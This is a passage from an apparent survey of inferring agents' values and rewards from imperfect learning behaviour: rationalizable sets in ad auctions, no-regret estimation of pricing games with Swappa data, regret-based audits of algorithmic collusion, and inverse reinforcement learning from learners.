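max over b′ with ΔP < 0 of (ΔC + ε)/ΔP ≤ v ≤ min over b′ with ΔP > 0 of (ΔC + ε)/ΔP

An alternative bid that brings the same number of clicks does not constrain v, but if it costs less, the regret is at least the amount saved.

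### Two records

Suppose the observer compares an advertiser's record with only two alternatives. The lower bid would have brought 0.2 fewer clicks per search and saved 10 cents, so ΔP = −0.2 and ΔC = −0.10. The higher bid would have brought 0.1 more clicks and cost 8 cents more, so ΔP = 0.1 and ΔC = 0.08. The two inequalities are

−0.2v ≤ −0.10 + ε, so v ≥ 0.5 − 5ε

0.1v ≤ 0.08 + ε, so v ≤ 0.8 + 10ε

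If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between 50 and 80 cents to it. It was right to buy the clicks that the lower bid would have given up, which cost 50 cents each, and right to pass up the extra clicks from the higher bid, which would have cost 80 cents each. If the observer allows a regret of 2 cents per search, the range widens to between 40 cents and $1.

Now suppose the lower bid would have saved 18 cents instead of 10. The first limit becomes v ≥ 0.9 − 5ε, and no value fits at zero regret. The advertiser paid 90 cents each for clicks that the lower bid would have given up, yet passed over extra clicks at 80 cents. If a click is worth more than 80 cents, they should have bid higher, and if it is worth less than 90 cents, they should have bid lower. The two limits meet when

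0.9 − 5ε = 0.8 + 10ε

which gives ε = 0.0067 and v = 0.867. This is the least regret that can explain the record, and only one value fits it.

| Regret allowed, in dollars per search | Values that fit the first record | Values that fit the second record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.80 | none |
| 0.0067 | 0.47 to 0.87 | 0.867 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

At every level of regret, the second record allows a narrower range of values, although the bidding is worse. This does not make a bad bidder's value easier to infer, because the observer doesn't know the true regret. The smallest regret that fits the record is only a lower limit on the true regret, and an advertiser who has made one visible mistake may have made larger ones.

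The least regret can also be negative. In the first record, the two limits meet at ε = −0.02 and a value of 60 cents. An advertiser with that value did 2 cents per search better than either fixed alternative would have done. Only an advertiser who varies their bids can do this, for instance by bidding more on days when clicks are cheap. If an advertiser always makes the same bid, that bid is one of the fixed alternatives, so the regret cannot be negative.

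### How quickly the interval widens

With only two alternatives, the interval widens in proportion to the regret allowed. An advertiser who can bid any whole number of cents has many more alternatives, and this changes the shape of the set. For a given value v, the least regret that fits the record is

r(v) = max over b′ of [v·ΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′)]

Nekipelov and colleagues prove that this curve is the boundary of the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid contributes a straight line, and r(v) is the height of the highest line at v. Two lines meet in a sharp corner, but many lines with slightly different slopes can trace out a smooth curve. Near its lowest point, such a curve is usually close to quadratic:

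r(v) ≈ r_min + c(v − v₀)²

Here r_min is the least regret that fits with any value, v₀ is the value at which it occurs, and c measures how sharply the curve bends. A value fits a regret of ε if r(v) ≤ ε, so the interval runs from v₀ − √((ε − r_min)/c) to v₀ + √((ε − r_min)/c). Its width is

2√((ε − r_min)/c)

The width thus grows as the square root of the excess regret, the amount by which ε exceeds the minimum. A square root rises steeply near zero, so even a little excess regret leaves many possible values.

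The advertiser who pays q² dollars for q clicks per search is an exact example. If they always get 0.4 clicks, they pay 16 cents and earn 0.4v − 0.16. The best fixed bid for someone with value v brings v/2 clicks and earns v²/4. The difference is

r(v) = v²/4 − 0.4v + 0.16 = (v − 0.8)²/4

At zero regret, only a value of 80 cents fits, the same value an observer would infer by assuming equilibrium. With a regret of 1 cent per search, any value from 60 cents to $1 fits. To narrow this range to 78–82 cents, the observer would have to know that the regret was 100 times smaller. If regret shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, the rate that exponential weights guarantees, making the range ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

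The advertiser who divides their time equally between 0.3 and 0.5 clicks also gets 0.4 on average. But they pay (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 17 cents for them, so the regret is 1 cent higher at every value:

r(v) = (v − 0.8)²/4 + 0.01

The equilibrium method gave two contradictory answers for this advertiser. The low-regret method gives one set of value and regret pairs, in which the least regret is 1 cent, at a value of 80 cents. That value is right if the advertiser was trying bids on either side of the best one. If they instead spent the first half of the week at 0.3 clicks, discovered that more clicks were worth the money, and settled on 0.5, their value is $1. The set is the same in both cases because it depends on averages and not on the order of the bids. It includes the true pair for the second case, a value of $1 and a regret of 2 cents, but an observer who picks the value with the least regret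 will still choose 80 cents.

The observer could get a smaller set by also assuming low swap regret. Hartline notes that the set for low swap regret always lies inside the set for low ordinary regret. The extra assumption would not help with this advertiser, since the two measures are equal when payoffs do not change over time.

### Computing and estimating the set

The computation is simple, because bids come in whole cents and the observer can set an upper limit on them:

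1. For each possible bid, calculate ΔP and ΔC from the record.
2. For each level of regret on a fine grid, calculate the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit on the value.
3. Find the smallest level of regret at which the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. This level and all higher ones make up the set.

Hartline points out that if the observer can rerun every auction with every alternative bid, the set is exact rather than a statistical estimate. But a week of searches may contain too many auctions to rerun, and an observer who works from a sample will get slightly wrong values for ΔP and ΔC.

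Nekipelov and colleagues show that these errors affect the set through a single function f, where f(z) is the change in payment when clicks change by z. They assume that clicks and payments rise continuously with the bid, that each extra click costs more than the last, and that regret has an upper limit. The error in the set is then no larger than the largest error in f. They measure the error in the set by the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point in either the true or the estimated set lies from the other set.

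If f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed limit, the error from N sampled auctions shrinks at the rate

(N⁻¹ log N)^(1/3)

The error shrinks slowly. Increasing the number of auctions 1,000-fold, from 10,000 to 10 million, reduces the expression from 0.097 to 0.012, which makes the error about 8 times smaller. Smoother functions allow faster rates, though never quite as fast as 1/√N. The equilibrium method of Athey and Nekipelov has an error of order N^(−1/3) under the same condition, so dropping the equilibrium assumption worsens the rate by a factor of only (log N)^(1/3), or about 2.4 for a million auctions.

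The rate describes how fast the estimated set approaches the true set, which may contain more than one value. Even with unlimited data and zero regret, the observer of the first record above could narrow the value only to between 50 and 80 cents.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software set the bids. Each account contained many listings, individual advertisements with their own bids. Since the same algorithm probably managed all the listings in an account, differences between those listings should mostly reflect their values and the competition.

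Because there were so many sets, the researchers summarised each one by a single point. A loss of 1 cent per search matters more to a small listing than to a large one, so they could not compare regrets in money across listings. Instead, they used relative regret, the share of the best fixed bid's profit that the advertiser failed to earn. For each listing, they chose the value that made this share smallest.

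This choice favours high values. For the advertiser who switches between 0.3 and 0.5 clicks, the regret in money is smallest at a value of 80 cents, where it is 1 cent out of a possible profit of 16 cents, or 6.25 per cent. At 85 cents the regret is slightly larger, but the possible profit is larger too, and the relative regret falls to 5.9 per cent. The method therefore returns 85 cents.

In each account, the smallest relative regret was practically zero (below 0.0001) or negative for about 30 per cent of the listings. For the other 70 per cent, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.4. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the first group as listings where bidding had settled and the second as listings where the algorithm was still learning. The two examples they plot fit this interpretation, since bids were still rising on the listing with the higher regret.

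The figures for the second group are strong evidence of imperfect bidding. If the smallest relative regret is 0.3, the advertiser lost at least 30 per cent of the profit they could have made with a fixed bid, whatever their value, as long as that value did not change during the week. The near-zero figures are weaker evidence that the first group bid well, because the value that would make an advertiser's bids almost optimal may not be their actual value.

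On average, advertisers bid about 60 per cent of their inferred value. Some bidding below value is expected in this kind of auction, but the point estimate favours high values and so may exaggerate the gap. The gap also tended to be slightly larger for listings with higher regret, although the correlation was small. For a few listings the inferred value was below the average bid, and the researchers suspect that the value of those listings changed during the week.

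Nobody outside the advertising firms knew what a click was worth to them, so the study could not test whether the inferred values were right. Such a test requires bidders whose values the researcher knows, as in a laboratory experiment.

### Estate agents with small budgets

In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) applied the method to people who bid for themselves. The property website Zillow had begun to auction advertising space to local estate agents, who paid each time the site displayed their advertisement. Jalaly and colleagues inferred values for agents in the six most active markets among those with enough bidders.

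Most of these agents had small budgets, and Zillow kept them out of some auctions so that their money would last. Budgets make values much harder to infer. If an agent's own bids spend the whole budget, and so would every higher bid, then ΔC = 0 for all of those alternatives and the inequality becomes

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ε

If a value and a regret satisfy the comparisons, so do twice the value and twice the regret, so the comparisons put no upper limit on the value. An observer can learn from payments how much a bidder wants something only while the bidder could still choose to pay more. A bidder who has spent everything will behave the same way whether an advertisement is worth twice its price or twenty times its price.

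The sets also had straight edges and sharp corners, unlike the smooth ones from Bing. Jalaly and colleagues explain that advertisers on Bing faced much more uncertainty about who would see and click on their advertisements, which rounded off the edges. The researchers also chose the value with the smallest regret in money rather than relative regret, because the relative measure favours larger values.

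Zillow recommended a bid to each agent, so Jalaly and colleagues could test whether agents had gained by experimenting. They used the value inferred from each agent's own bids to calculate the regret that the recommended bids would have produced. Half the agents did exactly as well as they would have done with the recommendations, in some cases because they had followed them. Another 29 per cent did better and 21 per cent did worse. This comparison is biased in the agents' favour, since the inferred value is the one that makes their own bidding look best. At first, agents used the recommended bid for fewer than half of their bid changes, but after five months they used it for almost all of them. Jalaly and colleagues conclude that the agents had not trusted the tool and were experimenting to find out whether it benefited them.

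Budgets also weaken the case for expecting low regret. The guarantee for exponential weights assumes that a choice in one round does not affect the payoffs in later rounds, but a bidder with a budget who spends money in one round has less to spend in later ones. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, study bidders who have a budget or a target return on their spending and who bid their value times a factor that they adjust over time. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret to all such bidders at once while respecting their limits, unless a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria can be solved efficiently.

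Yang and colleagues also simulated a market with three bidders who used common types of bidding software. The bids cycled, and each bidder's total regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions, so the regret per auction did not shrink. The theorem is about the worst case, and bidders in some markets may still do well. But an observer cannot assume that ε is small just because advertisers with tight budgets have been bidding with learning algorithms for a long time.

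## Applying the low-regret assumption to games in general

In an auction, each bidder has one unknown value that stays the same, and the observer can work out from the rules what any other bid would have brought. Most markets are harder to analyse. A shop's costs, for example, vary from one item to the next and are known only to the shop, and its sales depend on what other shops charge. *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the low-regret assumption to such cases. Its method applies to any repeated game with a finite number of actions, and the unknown can be anything that affects payoffs, such as costs or tastes.

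### Players with private information

In each round, chance determines a state θ that affects payoffs, and each player i receives a private signal t_i, called the player's type. In a pricing game, a seller's type is its cost in that round. Player i then chooses an action a_i and receives the payoff u_i(a, θ), where a lists all the players' actions.

Lomys and Magnolfi define regret separately for each type. For a seller with cost t_i, it is the extra profit the seller would have made by charging the best single price in every round when its cost was t_i, divided by the total number of rounds N. Negative regret counts as zero. They assume every type's regret shrinks to zero as N grows. The seller does not need to know its rivals' costs, or even who its rivals are.

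This assumption turns out to be equivalent to a condition on average play. Let ν(a, t, θ) be a joint distribution of actions, types and states. It is a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium if it satisfies two requirements. The first is consistency:

Σ over a of ν(a, t, θ) = π(t|θ) · ψ(θ) for every t and θ

Here ψ(θ) is the probability of the state, and π(t|θ) is the probability of the types in that state. Players can respond to their circumstances but cannot change how often those circumstances arise. The other requirement is coarse obedience:

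Σ over a, t₋ᵢ, θ of [u_i(a′_i, a₋ᵢ, θ) − u_i(a, θ)] · ν(a, t, θ) ≤ 0 for every player i, type t_i and action a′_i

The subscript −i stands for all the other players. A player who knows only their own type must not be able to gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action.

Lomys and Magnolfi prove that every type's regret vanishes if and only if the observed frequencies of actions, types and states approach the set of these equilibria. With the observed frequencies in place of ν, the left-hand side of coarse obedience equals what type t_i would have gained per round by always playing a′_i. Consistency follows from the law of large numbers, because states and types are drawn independently each round. Since the theorem holds in both directions, the observer can replace the learning process with these two conditions without losing any implication of the no-regret assumption.

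### Two sellers and two prices

In Lomys and Magnolfi's running example, two sellers each charge either 4 or 8. A seller who charges p while the rival charges p′ makes a sale with probability

s(p, p′) = e^(−p/3) / (1 + e^(−p/3) + e^(−p′/3))

The expected profit is s(p, p′) · (p − t), where t is the seller's cost. Costs follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, restricted to values between 0 and 6.

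| Own price | Rival's price | Chance of a sale | Profit if cost is 2 | Profit if cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 17.3% | 0.345 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 8 | 19.8% | 0.395 | 0.198 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.2% | 0.313 | 0.261 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.1% | 0.366 | 0.305 |

A seller's better price switches from 4 to 8 at a cost of about 2.2 if the rival charges 8 and about 2.3 if the rival charges 4. Coarse obedience therefore requires a seller to charge 4 at any cost below 2.2 and 8 at any cost above 2.3. Consistency determines how often each case occurs. If costs can take any value in the range, about 77 per cent of them are above the switching point, so each seller should charge 8 in about that share of rounds.

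The observer infers the costs from the prices. A share of 77 per cent fits a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a mean of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 2. With more prices to choose from, there are more switching points, and the frequency of each price gives information about a different part of the cost distribution.

Mistakes are harder to detect here than in the auctions, where a bidder with a fixed value can make bids that no value explains without some regret. When a seller's costs can vary, some distribution of costs will explain the seller's prices with no regret, however often the seller charges the high price. Suppose the cost is always 3, but the seller charges 4 in a quarter of the rounds out of habit, losing about 0.1 each time. An observer who assumes no regret will conclude that the cost was below 2.3 in those rounds.

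### Data that never settle

Ordinary statistics treats observations as independent draws from one distribution, so the frequencies in a growing sample approach fixed limits. A learner's actions depend on what happened earlier, and the theorem guarantees only that their frequencies approach a set, within which they may keep changing and never settle at one point.

For example, suppose two firms repeatedly choose between technical standards A and B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both use A for the first 10 rounds, B until round 100, A until round 1,000, and so on. Neither firm ever has any regret, because each makes the best reply to the other in every round. But the share of rounds with A is 100 per cent after 10 rounds, 10 per cent after 100, 91 per cent after 1,000 and 9 per cent after 10,000. However long the observer waits, there is no stable frequency to estimate.

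Lomys and Magnolfi therefore define the identified set as all the parameters whose equilibrium predictions the observed frequencies approach. After a finite number of rounds the frequencies may still be some way off, and the observer has to decide how much regret to allow. Since sampling theory does not apply, Lomys and Magnolfi use the guarantees for learning algorithms instead:

1. Take an upper limit on each type's expected regret. They use K√(φ ln k / N), where K is the largest possible difference in payoff, k is the number of actions and φ is the probability of the type.
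2. Apply Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds m times its expected value with a probability of at most 1/m.
3. Divide the acceptable probability of error, α, equally among all M types of all the players. The regret allowed for each type is then

ε = (M/α) · K√(φ ln k / N)

4. Keep every parameter value for which the observed actions could have arisen without any type's regret exceeding its ε.

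The resulting confidence region contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − α. The observer must check candidate values one by one on a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

This approach needs a very large record. In simulations with two sellers, five prices, five possible costs and α = 0.05, the allowed regret is 10/0.05 = 200 times the limit on expected regret. After 500,000 rounds, the region still included standard deviations of up to 9.30, when the true value was 1. After 4 million rounds, it had narrowed to standard deviations between 0.83 and 1.61 and means between 2.83 and 3.15.

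Even so, the formula may be too optimistic for sellers who see only their own profits, although Lomys and Magnolfi state it for them. It has the form of a guarantee for learners who see what every action would have earned. For learners who see only their own profits, Hartline quotes a guarantee that is larger by a factor of 2.63√k, which is almost 6 for five prices.

### Tighter regions from stronger assumptions

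Learners usually do much better than their guarantees. Lomys and Magnolfi simulated sellers who used regret matching, an algorithm that chooses each price with a probability proportional to the regret for not having always charged it. Over 500 runs of 100,000 rounds, the average regret was about a tenth of the worst-case expected regret. A confidence region based on the simulated regrets was much smaller than the worst-case regions, even though it used a shorter record. But an observer needs a good idea of which algorithm the sellers use to take this shortcut.

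The observer can also make stronger assumptions about the sellers' environment and feedback. Suppose each price has the same distribution of profits in every round, and the seller can work out what every price would have earned. A good learner then soon stops charging prices that are clearly worse, so its total regret stays below a fixed limit and its regret per round shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. With ten times as many rounds, the observer can cut the allowed regret by a factor of 10 instead of about 3. The limit is higher when two prices are almost equally profitable, because the seller takes longer to tell them apart.

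### Used phones on Swappa

Lomys and Magnolfi applied the method to Swappa, an American marketplace where independent sellers list used smartphones. From July to December 2023 they collected 259,102 daily observations of iPhones on sale from 4,980 sellers. They estimated costs for the two largest sellers, who made the most pricing decisions and so seemed the most likely to use pricing software. They treated each phone on each day as one round.

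To compare different models, they measured prices and costs relative to the price of the same model on Decluttr, which buys used phones and resells them. They sorted these relative prices into five groups and estimated the chance of a sale from the seller's own price and the average price of competing phones. The estimated chance ranged from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent a day. They also made the stronger assumptions about environment and feedback, which allowed them to use the 1/N rate.

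The two sellers' estimated average costs were $56 to $90 below Decluttr's prices, and their estimated average markups were $21 to $51 per phone. Lomys and Magnolfi compared these with markups at Gazelle, another centralized reseller. For a popular version of the iPhone 13, they estimated markups of $82 to $136 at Gazelle and $29 to $69 for the Swappa sellers. For the iPhone 11, the ranges overlap, at $58 to $83 for Gazelle and $32 to $76 for the Swappa sellers, so the evidence that centralized resellers earn more is weaker for older phones.

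All the Swappa cost estimates depend on the no-regret assumption. Lomys and Magnolfi had no records of the sellers' actual costs to compare the estimates with, and did not observe whether the sellers used pricing algorithms. When they dropped the stronger assumptions as a check, they found similar costs, $66 to $103 below Decluttr's prices. But the worst-case limits on regret would have been too loose for a sample of this size, so they scaled them down by the ratio of actual to worst-case regret in their simulations. The check therefore assumes that the Swappa sellers learned about as well as the simulated ones.

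The model also treats each day's profit separately, although a phone that does not sell today may sell tomorrow. A seller who accounts for this will hold out for a higher price, and the method will attribute it to a higher cost. The true costs could therefore be lower than estimated, and the markups larger.

### Assuming low swap regret

As in auctions, assuming low swap regret gives the observer a smaller set. The inequality must now hold separately for each action a_i that the player takes:

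Σ over a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ of [u_i(a′_i, a₋ᵢ, θ) − u_i(a_i, a₋ᵢ, θ)] · ν(a, t, θ) ≤ 0 for every a_i and a′_i

Adding these inequalities over all a_i gives coarse obedience, so any pattern of play that passes the stricter test also passes the weaker one, but the reverse is not true. Hartline gives an example from a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalizes ties. Half the time one player chooses scissors and the other paper, and the other half they swap roles. Neither player would gain by committing to any single action, including rock. But whenever a player chooses paper, the opponent has chosen scissors, so the player would gain by replacing paper with rock. With only two actions, as in the example with prices of 4 and 8, the tests are the same.

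An earlier version of *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, by Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2021), used the stricter assumption. The later version assumes less about the players and may not lose much precision. Swap regret shrinks more slowly than ordinary regret, and with k prices the guarantee in Hartline's review is √k times as large, or about 2.2 times for five prices. An observer with a finite record must therefore allow more regret under the stricter assumption, which offsets some or all of the precision it adds. Lomys and Magnolfi leave open which assumption gives the smaller region in practice.

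### Sellers who learn to collude

The main objection to the method is that pricing algorithms may learn to collude. In many simulations, sellers using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, have reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Hartline describes two ways this can happen. An algorithm that remembers the last round's prices can learn to punish a rival for undercutting. An algorithm without memory can end up with high prices by mistake, because it treats its payoffs as draws from a fixed distribution even though they depend on a rival that is also learning.

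The table of profits shows how collusion would mislead the observer. Two sellers with costs of 2 earn 0.345 each if both charge 4, and 0.366 each if both charge 8. When both charge 8, either could earn 0.395 by undercutting the other. If their algorithms learn to stay at 8, each seller's regret stays at about 0.03 per round. An observer who assumes no regret will infer costs above 2.2 and so underestimate the colluding sellers' markups.

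Lomys and Magnolfi reply that collusion is mainly a concern in markets with few sellers. They intend their method for decentralized markets, where even Q-learning and similar algorithms fail to reach collusive prices. This is a reasonable defence of the Swappa study, since 417 sellers had phones listed on the site on an average day. But restricting the method this way excludes concentrated markets, where regulators have the most reason to want estimates of costs and markups.

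Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use regret to test for collusion instead of assuming that there is none. Their audit asks whether a seller's prices would be nearly optimal at some plausible cost. The regulator specifies a range of costs and calculates

min over c of [ max over σ of the average gain from applying σ ]

where c is the cost and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another. This is the smallest swap regret that fits the record, and the seller passes if it is low. The calculation adapts the rationalizable set, with a seller's cost in place of a bidder's value.

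One of their examples shows why the audit uses swap regret. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each seller's product at between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.178 per buyer, more than the 0.177 it would earn from the best single price, so it has no ordinary regret. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60, while keeping the 0.30 price, would raise its profit to 0.191 per buyer, so its swap regret is positive.

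The problem can also arise without such inside knowledge. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market without it in which one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds, yet both have vanishing ordinary regret. These high prices are consistent with Lomys and Magnolfi's assumption, so their identified set would still include the true costs. The sellers could not both have vanishing swap regret at such prices.

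### Payoffs that the observer cannot see

A regulator usually sees only the sales at the price a seller charged. If the seller's software chooses prices at random and records the probabilities, the regulator can estimate sales at the other prices by propensity scoring. In each round, the regulator divides the sales at the chosen price by the probability of choosing it, and enters zero for every other price. A price with a probability of 0.1 then has its sales multiplied by ten in about one round out of ten, which gives the right average. The same technique lets an observer estimate a rationalizable set without seeing the payoffs of the actions the agent didn't take. But the estimates are noisy for rare prices. In Hartline's account of the audit, halving the smallest probability quadruples the number of rounds required.

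Propensity scoring cannot help with prices that the seller never charges. For those prices, the 2025 version of the audit uses the highest sales consistent with the data, assuming that raising a price never increases sales. Suppose that in the earlier pricing game, a seller with a cost of 1 and its rival both always charge 4. The seller makes a sale 17.3 per cent of the time and earns 0.518. At a price of 5 it would earn 0.520, so it would gain almost nothing by switching. The regulator, however, knows only that the chance of a sale at 5 is at most 17.3 per cent, which allows for a profit of up to 0.69 and therefore a regret of up to 0.17. To show that its regret is low, the seller has to charge the higher price occasionally.

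Even with good data, a colluding seller can pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices failed when the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range of plausible costs extended far above the true ones. A regulator can investigate the costs and narrow the range. The audit is less useful to an observer trying to infer the costs, who would already need to know them to tell whether a high price reflects high costs or collusion.

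## Modelling the learning rule and reading goals from each update

The low-regret methods use averages over a whole record and ignore the order of the actions, even though the order is also evidence. An advertiser who moves from a lower bid to a higher one and stays there has probably found the extra clicks worth the price. An observer who knows how a learner turns experience into new behaviour can infer the learner's rewards from each change. The observer may then learn more from two imperfect policies than from either alone.

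A change in behaviour shows only what the learner believes is an improvement. For example, a subscriber who gives up thrillers after one bad one has updated in the wrong direction. The observer therefore needs either a learner that evaluates its options accurately or enough updates for the errors to average out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of imperfect people allowed for error but kept the policy fixed over time. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) lets the policy change as the agent learns. In its example, Bob watches his friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Nobody can explain the rules in a language Bob understands, but Alice's mistakes and corrections show him what to do and what to avoid, and he may end up playing better than she does.

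### Rewards from a single improvement

Like the expert in the maximum-causal-entropy model, this learner gets a bonus for random choices, here written as α times their entropy. (The constant α equals 1/β in the earlier formulas.) It improves in rounds. First it works out Q₁(s, a), the total it can expect, including later entropy bonuses, if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its current policy π₁. Its next policy is

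π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This step is known as a soft policy improvement. It is the Boltzmann rule with the values of the learner's current policy in place of Q*. An observer who knows both policies can reverse it:

1. Taking logarithms gives α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) − α ln Z(s). The last term depends only on the state.
2. Shaping shifts action values in the same way, so α ln π₂ is the action value of π₁ under some shaped reward function R̄.
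3. Splitting this action value into immediate reward and discounted later value gives α ln π₂(a|s) = R̄(s, a) + γ · E[α ln π₂(a′|s′) − α ln π₁(a′|s′)], where the old policy π₁ chooses the next action a′.
4. The average of ln π₁ − ln π₂ over the choices of π₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π₁ || π₂). Rearranging gives

R̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁(·|s′) || π₂(·|s′))]

The first term is what Cao and colleagues' formula gives for an expert with policy π₂ when v is set to zero. The second term corrects for the learner still changing, and it is zero once the two policies are the same.

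In the simplest case there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. If α = 0.5, the learner's next policy picks the better action e²/(e² + 1) = 88.1 per cent of the time. The correction is the same for both actions, so the inferred gap between them is

0.5 · ln(0.881/0.119) = 1

which is right. The old policy makes no difference to this answer. With only one state, there is no later behaviour to improve, and a soft improvement reaches the final policy in one step from any starting point. In a bandit problem, such a learner is already an expert after one update.

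The correction matters when actions lead to further choices. Suppose the earlier subscriber can watch a film worth 2 or a series whose two episodes are worth 1 and 4, with γ = 0.5. So far they have switched off after the first episode three times out of four. With α = 0.5, a soft improvement makes them almost certain to watch the second episode if they reach it, but they still choose the film on the home screen 67 per cent of the time, because they value the first episode as if they would still usually switch off after it.

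| State | Action | Probability after the update | Reward inferred for an expert | Reward inferred for a learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Film | 67% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Home screen | First episode | 33% | −0.56 | 0.80 |
| Mid-series | Second episode | 99.97% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mid-series | Switch off | 0.03% | −4.00 | −4.00 |

An observer who assumes the new policy is an expert's will infer rewards that make the film the best choice. The correction adds 1.36 to the first episode's reward, which makes starting the series better than choosing the film by 1, its true advantage. The corrected rewards match the shaped rewards from the earlier example of this subscriber, except for a constant on the home screen. The observer can now recommend the series, even though the subscriber still usually picks the film.

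This model assumes the learner knows a great deal. To make the update, the subscriber must know how good the second episode is, even though they have seldom watched it. A subscriber who has never seen a second episode cannot work out Q₁, so their next policy will not be an exact soft improvement.

### From policies to recorded actions

An observer normally sees actions, not policies. Jacq and colleagues assume a separate batch of actions from each of the learner's policies and proceed as follows:

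1. Fit a policy to each batch, with a small bonus for randomness so that no fitted policy becomes too certain.
2. Use the formula to calculate a shaped reward function from each pair of successive policies.
3. Find the one reward function that best explains all of these, allowing a different shaping for each update.

In large tasks, the last step tended to get stuck on reward functions that did not generalise. Jacq and colleagues therefore start it from a reward function that imitates the last observed policy, so imitation may account for part of their success in those tasks.

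They first tested the formula in a small grid world where the observer knew two policies exactly. The learner's first policy was random and scored −19.7. One soft improvement raised its score to 0.72, still far below the maximum of 5.68. An agent trained on the inferred rewards reached 5.68.

In the next test the observer saw only 1,000 actions per update and assumed soft improvements whatever the learner was doing.

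| Learner's actual rule | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in every case except Q-learning, where the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The observer assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, but this hurt it only slightly, because α multiplies both terms of the formula and a wrong value only rescales the inferred rewards.

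Jacq and colleagues then turned to simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They showed the observer some of the early updates and scaled the scores so that the first observed policy scored 0 and the last scored 1. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher, a robot arm, 1.40 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 1.53 on Ant, which has four legs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score was −0.99, worse than the first observed policy. Hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer therefore inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

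### Following the gradient

Many learning algorithms change a policy gradually instead of recalculating it in each round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, by Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, presents a method for learners of this kind. The policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ, which the learner moves along the gradient, the direction that raises its expected total reward fastest. The learner need not improve with every update, since too long a step can lower the expected reward.

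With one state and two actions, a single number is enough. Let the probability of the better action be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the rewards are 1 and 0, raising θ increases the expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p). A learner that starts at θ = 0 and multiplies the gradient by a learning rate of η = 0.4 moves θ by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which raises p from 50 to 52.5 per cent. An observer who knows θ and η can reverse the calculation:

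reward gap = 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.25) = 1

An expert of this kind would always choose the better action, whatever the size of the gap.

For larger problems, Ramponi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). For a car, the features might be delays and crashes, and the unknown weights w say how much each one matters. Let G_t be the matrix showing how the expected discounted total of each feature responds to each element of θ. An update is then

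θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t G_t w

This is linear in w. The observer can therefore choose the weights by least squares, minimising the total squared difference between the observed changes Δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t and the predicted ones:

ŵ = (Σ η_t² G_tᵀG_t)⁻¹ Σ η_t G_tᵀΔ_t

The inverse exists only if the features affect the updates in different ways. If every change in driving style that prevents crashes also causes delays in the same proportion, we cannot tell from the updates how much the driver cares about each.

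An observer who has only a record of actions must first estimate θ for each batch by finding the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. The observer estimates G_t from the same actions. If the learning rates are unknown, the observer guesses them, solves for the weights, uses the weights to improve the guess, and repeats until the rates and weights stop changing.

### Noise and unknown learning rates

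A single update is usually small compared with the error in estimating a policy. In the example with two actions, suppose the observer sees 1,000 choices before the update and 1,000 after it. The standard error of the estimated change in θ is about 0.09, almost as large as the change, so the inferred reward gap is 1 ± 0.9. Reducing the error in the reward gap to 0.1 would take 80,000 choices from each policy. Observing ten successive updates, with 1,000 choices per policy, would give about the same precision because the total change would be almost ten times larger.

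More updates do not remove every error. If the observer's estimates of the gradient are noisy, least squares systematically understates the rewards, because the noise adds to the squares it divides by. When the true gradient is 0.25 and the estimates have an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the inferred gap approaches

0.25² / (0.25² + 0.1²) = 0.86

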